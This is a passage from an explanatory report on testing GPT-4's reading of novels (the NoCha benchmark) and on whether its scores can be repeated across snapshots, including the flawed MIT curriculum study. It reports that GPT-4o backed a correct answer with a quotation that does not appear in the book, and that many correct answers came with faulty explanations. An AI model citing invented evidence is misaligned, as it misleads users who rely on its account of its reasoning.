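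A model could get a high score on *Alice* without remembering any particular sentence. Most of the names in the book are Alice's, so a model that recognized the book from its style could get most of the answers right. Even that recognition is a problem for a test of reading.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether familiarity with a book helped GPT-4 with other tasks. When it guessed a book's year of publication from a 250-word passage, its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least, probably because it recognized the books it knew well and recalled their dates. There was much weaker evidence that familiarity helped it estimate how much time passes in a passage, which depends more on the passage itself. Its estimates agreed better with people's for the best-known tenth than for the least-known tenth, but the difference could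 be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the best-known and least-known fifths.

Changing the names in a famous novel doesn't prevent a model from recognizing it. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels that another benchmark had altered this way, and it recognized the originals and identified the changes.

### True and false claims about recent novels

Karpinska and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using new books. Their test, NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), covers 63 books from 2023 and 2024, plus four classics. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same thing. An example on NoCha's website comes from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim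 is that she can. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

The model gets the whole book and one claim, writes a short explanation and answers true or false. It later gets the other claim in the same way. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so the expected score from guessing is

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

or 25%. A model that called every claim false would get half of the claims right but none of the pairs.

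| Model | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4o had the best score of the 11 models. The study tested the two OpenAI models on only 617 pairs because the other books were too long for them, but GPT-4o also came first on the 354 pairs that all the leading models answered.

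To see how well people do, the researchers had new readers of six of the books judge 152 of the claims, and the readers agreed with the original labels on 148 (97.4%). For pairs, the human score is either 95% or 97%, because the paper reports agreement on 72 of 76 but describes only two pairs with a disagreement, which would make it 74. One disagreement arose because the claim's writer had confused *The Great Gatsby* with a film of it. The new readers had university degrees, and most had already written claims about other books for the project. An average reader might do somewhat worse, but the gap between people and GPT-4 Turbo is still very large.

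Remembering books from training doesn't seem to have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score much. Its training data ran to December 2023, so it could have included some of the 2023 books but probably none of the 2024 ones. The model scored 39.5% on the 2023 books and 39.6% on the 2024 books. It did much better on *The Great Gatsby*, getting 10 of 15 pairs right, but 15 pairs are too few to prove anything.

The scores in the table also show that GPT-4 Turbo usually erred by rejecting a true claim. It got 353 true claims and 486 false claims right, including both claims in 248 pairs. It must therefore have called both claims false in 238 pairs (39%) and both true in 105 (17%). It got both wrong in only 26 pairs (4%).

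Some of the published examples suggest why models do this. In one, the claim is that a publisher apologizes to the narrator for a bad review, though the book only implies the reason for the apology. GPT-4o rejected the claim because it found no direct link between the apology and the review. The prompt told models to answer "false" if any part of a claim was false, which may have made them too strict about things the author left unsaid.

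### How much of the difficulty comes from length

GPT-4 Turbo looks much worse on NoCha than on the popular "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model to find it. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on that test with 128,000 tokens of text. The gap is partly due to NoCha's strict scoring, since GPT-4 Turbo got 68% of the individual claims right, but finding a sentence that doesn't belong is also much easier than following a plot.

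Karpinska and colleagues asked readers of eight books to sort 121 pairs by how much of the book was needed to judge them. A sentence or two was enough for only 12% of the pairs, while 48% required evidence from across the book.

| Evidence needed | Six leading models together | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 59.8% | 6 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| A longer passage | 47.6% | 9 of 34 | 22 of 34 |
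| The whole book | 41.6% | 20 of 44 | 21 of 44 |

The six models together scored 18 points higher on pairs that needed only a sentence or two. GPT-4 Turbo showed almost no such gap (46% against 45%), but 13 pairs are far too few to tell whether it was an exception. The 18-point gap isn't very precise either, because it comes from six models answering the same few questions.

A more direct test of length used collections of stories and essays. The researchers asked about one piece at a time, giving the model either the whole collection or only that piece. On the three collections that fit in its context window, GPT-4 Turbo got 20 of 51 pairs right with the whole collection and 28 with the single piece. GPT-4o got 29 and 36. The extra text seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat. But GPT-4 Turbo still failed on almost half of the pairs when given single pieces, which averaged under 8,000 tokens,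 so length explains only part of its difficulty.

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy also varied by genre. It got 70% of pairs right for historical fiction, 40% for contemporary fiction and 34% for fantasy, science fiction and other speculative books. The 70% figure is based on only 37 pairs, but the combined results of the other leading models showed the same order. A model can use general knowledge to follow a story set in the real world, but it can learn the rules of an invented world only from the book. This fits the results on short passages, where GPT-4 also did worse when general knowledge didn't help.

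The models sometimes gave the right answer with a faulty explanation. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read themselves. Of GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers, 27 of 60 (45%) had a faulty explanation, compared with 15 of 69 (22%) for GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who had helped a character dispose of a body, but the quotation it gave as support included a sentence that is not in the book.

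Showing a model only parts of a book also has drawbacks. Karpinska and colleagues used a search program to pick the 50 excerpts most relevant to each claim, about 17% of a book on average, and gave those to GPT-4o. On the pairs that all the leading models had answered, it scored 51%, compared with 58% with the full text. With excerpts, GPT-4o did well when a sentence or two was enough evidence (11 of 15 pairs correct) but poorly when the evidence ran through the whole book (24 of 58).

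### Summaries of books

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for a summary of a book than to give it a list of true and false claims, but summaries are much harder to grade. Karpinska and colleagues argued that no automatic method could reliably check long answers. Another language model used as the grader may mark down correct details that are missing from the reference answer, or give different scores to similar mistakes.

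In an earlier project, FABLES, people who had already read the books judged whether models' summaries were faithful to them. Karpinska and colleagues cite it as evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized poorly, even when given only a small part of a text. They also used false claims from FABLES, and others written by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, to train the people who wrote NoCha's pairs. About 30% of the pairs in the final test include a claim that a model wrote.

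### Later models and longer novels

Newer tests use longer books and require more than true-or-false answers. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 models on whole novels that averaged over 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese, at least about twice the length of NoCha's books. Most of the models struggled, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, did not. Models could also do much better with the full text than with selected excerpts. However, *SagaScale* used sources such as Wikipedia pages to create its questions, so some of the novels may be well known enough for models to remember their plots.

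*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested whether seven models could summarize a novel's plot, describe its world and work out how much time passes in the story. None remained reliable beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average NoCha book. The paper came out in March 2026 but was first posted in May 2025, so the models are older than the publication date suggests.

Who writes the questions also affects how hard a test is. *CLIPPER* (2025) generated its claims about books automatically to avoid the cost of paying readers. It describes NoCha's human-written claims as much harder to verify, so a high score on an automatically generated test may not carry over to NoCha. Fiction.liveBench, a test described by Epoch AI, uses stories from a site for amateur writers and has 36 questions that require a model to follow the order of events and work out what the characters know.

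Gemini 2.5 Pro's result suggests that the first GPT-4's small context window and GPT-4 Turbo's weak grasp of long plots were not permanent limits of language models. Both 2026 studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't measure how well those models read a novel.

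## Whether the results can be repeated

A score is good evidence about GPT-4 only if another researcher who runs the same test gets about the same result. Results can differ because of randomness in the model's output, the wording of the prompt, or a different snapshot of the model that OpenAI has released under the same name. Randomness usually changed GPT-4's scores by a few points at most, but on some tasks a change of wording or snapshot changed them by around fifty points.

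### Chance in a single run

OpenAI's technical report gives some of the post-trained model's multiple-choice scores twice, once with the exam results and once in the comparison with the base model. They don't always agree:

| Exam | Questions | With the exam results | In the base-model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 55 | 72.7% (40 right) | 69.1% (38 right) |
| AP English Language | 45 | 53.3% (24 right) | 51.1% (23 right) |
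| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 74.7% (807 right) | 74.7% (807 right) |

None of these questions included images, so the differences can't come from testing the model with and without image input. OpenAI didn't explain them. The most likely explanation is that it ran the English exams twice, since at a temperature of 0.3 GPT-4 can write a different explanation each time and reach a different answer. The medical scores match exactly, as they would if OpenAI used the same run for both.

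The size of the differences fits this explanation. If qᵢ is the chance that the model gets question i right on any one run, the standard deviation of the number of right answers is

SD = √[Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)]

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the variance of its score. Suppose that GPT-4 had an even chance of getting each of 10 of the 55 Literature questions right, and always answered the others the same way. The standard deviation of its score would be √(10 × 0.25), or about 1.6 questions, so a gap of two questions between runs would be ordinary.

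Averaging many runs removes most of this noise. Martínez did this for the multiple-choice part of the bar exam and got almost exactly the original score.

### The prime-number test

The best-known evidence that GPT-4 changed between snapshots comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The study gave the March and June 2023 snapshots the same prompts at a temperature of 0.1. One prompt asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. In the first version of the study, the March snapshot classified 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly and the June snapshot 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

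Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering yes and zero by always answering no. They made 500 composite (non-prime) numbers by multiplying pairs of primes, leaving out any with a factor below 30. The March snapshot called almost all of these prime and the June snapshot called almost all of them composite, so both seemed to be guessing.

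Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own in a revised version that October:

| Snapshot | Primes right | Composites right | All numbers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March snapshot's 84.0% doesn't by itself show real skill, because a simple shortcut would score about the same. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these are even or end in 5. Someone who called any number that is even or ends in 5 composite, and the rest prime, would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for a total of about 84%. The same shortcut would get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong.

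The written answers don't fully show whether the March snapshot was calculating. Chen and colleagues read eight of them and judged the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. In one answer, GPT-4 wrongly said that dividing 4,323 by 3 leaves a remainder. In another, it listed the primes up to 139 and said that none divided 19,997, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor thought GPT-4 was only pretending to check. Chen and colleagues reported that when they asked again, GPT-4 went through the primes one by one, but it could still have been asserting each result without working it out.

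### A changed habit or a lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished what a model can do (its capability) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behavior). A model gets its capabilities mainly from the first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Developers regularly do cheaper later training, which can make a model more or less likely to use a capability it already has. They concluded that the study showed a change in behavior but gave no evidence of a lost capability.

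Another test by Chen and colleagues supports this better than their test with primes does. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in each of 500 short ranges, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

| Task | Snapshot | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Average length of answer with it |
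|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | March | 59.6% | 84.0% | 638 characters |
| Primes | June | 51.0% | 51.1% | 4 characters |
| Happy numbers | March | 27.0% | 83.6% | 2,164 characters |
| Happy numbers | June | 32.0% | 35.2% | 10 characters |

Without the instruction, the June snapshot did slightly better than the March one at counting happy numbers. With the instruction, the March snapshot wrote out the calculation and usually got the right total, while the June snapshot gave only a number despite the instruction. It scored 35.2%, hardly better than the 33% or so it would have scored by always answering "1". The drop from March to June therefore seems to come from the missing calculation steps.

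This doesn't prove that the June snapshot could still do the task. Testing that directly would have meant finding a prompt that made it write out the steps, then counting how often it was right. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. They also listed sensitivity to prompts as one of three hard problems in testing language models, because a score may reflect the prompt more than the model.

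In programming, a change in format was enough to reverse the result. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy Leetcode problems straight to the site's automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code despite the instruction to produce only code. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June snapshot passed 70% and the March snapshot still passed 52%.

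Other scores changed much less. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1% on 340 medical licensing questions and rose from 24.6% to 27.2% on 467 visual puzzles. Multiple-choice exam results may therefore change less between snapshots than results on tasks that depend on a long written calculation or an exact format.

For GPT-4 users, a change in the model's behavior can be as disruptive as a loss of ability. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that the model was getting worse, but he complained in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* that OpenAI changed it without publishing release notes. Researchers who use the undated name "gpt-4" have the same problem.

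### The perfect score on the MIT curriculum

Some results fail to repeat because the original test was faulty. In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test drawn from the courses for MIT's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The researchers collected 4,550 questions from problem sets and exams, and tested GPT-4 on 288 that had no images.

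GPT-4 also graded the answers by comparing them with the official solutions. If it marked an answer wrong, the program tried the question again with a different prompt. The share of questions solved rose from 90% with a plain prompt to 93% with solved examples, 95% with a chain of thought, 97% with self-criticism and 100% when the prompt told GPT-4 to act as various experts.

Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, examined the data and code within days. Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, in *What follows is a critical analysis*, compared the result to a student's getting the answers just before a test. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan reproduced parts of the code in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023). The students found several faults:

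- **Impossible questions.** At least 10 of the 288 lacked information needed to solve them. Honest grading would therefore have capped the score at about 96.5%.
- **Leaked answers.** The program chose solved examples by looking for similar questions. Some were nearly identical to the question GPT-4 had to answer, so the prompt contained the solution.
- **Retries guided by the answer key.** GPT-4 got up to 15 graded attempts at a question. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.
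- **A programming error.** The code for the plain prompt swapped two inputs. It told GPT-4 that it *was* the question, and asked it to answer the name of an expert.

The retries have the same flaw as the early studies of self-correction, which used the answer key to decide when to stop. Using GPT-4 as the grader added another risk, because it could repeat a mistake it had made in writing the answer.

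The students then ran the plain-prompt test again and graded the answers with help from outside experts. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% were incorrect, and the rest were either graded "mostly correct" or belonged to invalid questions. Analytics India Magazine's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* reported 62.5%, which probably came from an earlier stage of the grading. Chowdhuri and colleagues warned that they hadn't finished checking the grades. Even so, the 95% interval around 58% runs from about 48% to 68%, far below the original 90%.

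Iddo Drori, who had posted the paper, withdrew it on 24 June, nine days later. In his withdrawal note, he mentioned only a lack of permission to release the data and a model trained on it. The same day, three MIT professors who were co-authors said in a statement that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors, despite hearing about problems that needed fixing first. The statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree," Wccftech reported. According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), one of the professors, Armando Solar-Lezama, also said that instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had.

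The students' criticism was narrower than the professors' last sentence. The students said the paper hadn't shown that GPT-4 could pass the courses, but they didn't say that it couldn't. A score of about 58% on hard university questions is far from perfect but still substantial.

One result in the paper does agree with independent work. The paper reports that GPT-4 scored 87% on ReClor, the test of logical reading, and Liu, Teng and colleagues found 87.2%. ReClor has fixed multiple-choice answers, so there is much less room for grading errors.

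### When OpenAI retired GPT-4

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat any of these experiments on the original model. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025 but kept it in the API, which lets programs send prompts to a model. It then removed the 32,768-token versions from the API on 6 June 2025 and gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026, according to a list a user posted in the *Deprecation notice* thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0613, the last snapshot of the original GPT-4, on 23 October 2026, along with the last GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o.

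In July 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, which made reproducible research difficult. The first two GPT-4 snapshots lasted about three years, long enough for most of the studies that tested them. Some later research will also become impossible to repeat after 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots.

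### What researchers can still check

Published outputs are the most useful material left. Chen and colleagues released their prompts and GPT-4's responses, so anyone can still grade the responses by a different rule or check them for signs of guessing. Katz and colleagues published GPT-4's bar exam essays, which trained examiners could still grade without knowing who wrote them. Transcripts of the university exam in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* are also public.

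Researchers can also use the public test questions to fill gaps in the human comparisons. Wu, Qiu and colleagues, for example, didn't give their counterfactual tasks to people, so someone could do that now and compare the results with GPT-4's published scores. Running the same questions on a newer model, however, wouldn't show whether the original result for GPT-4 was right.

Code alone is less useful. The MIT students published a notebook for repeating their test, but GPT-4 is no longer available to run it on. Anyone with a copy of an open model such as Meta's Llama can keep using that model, but OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Outsiders also can't train the same model again without the training data. They can't check most of OpenAI's exam results either, because OpenAI didn't publish its full question sets or all of the model's answers.

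OpenAI says in its retirement policy that developers may in some cases be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated computing capacity, and it directs them to its sales team. The policy has no equivalent program for researchers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, but as little as two weeks for previews, which included the first versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

OpenAI could let outside researchers repeat the tests without releasing the weights, by keeping a frozen copy of GPT-4 and running their prompts on it. Researchers could then test whether the June snapshot could count happy numbers when it wrote out the steps, or how often GPT-4 would fail Arkoudas's problems in new conversations.
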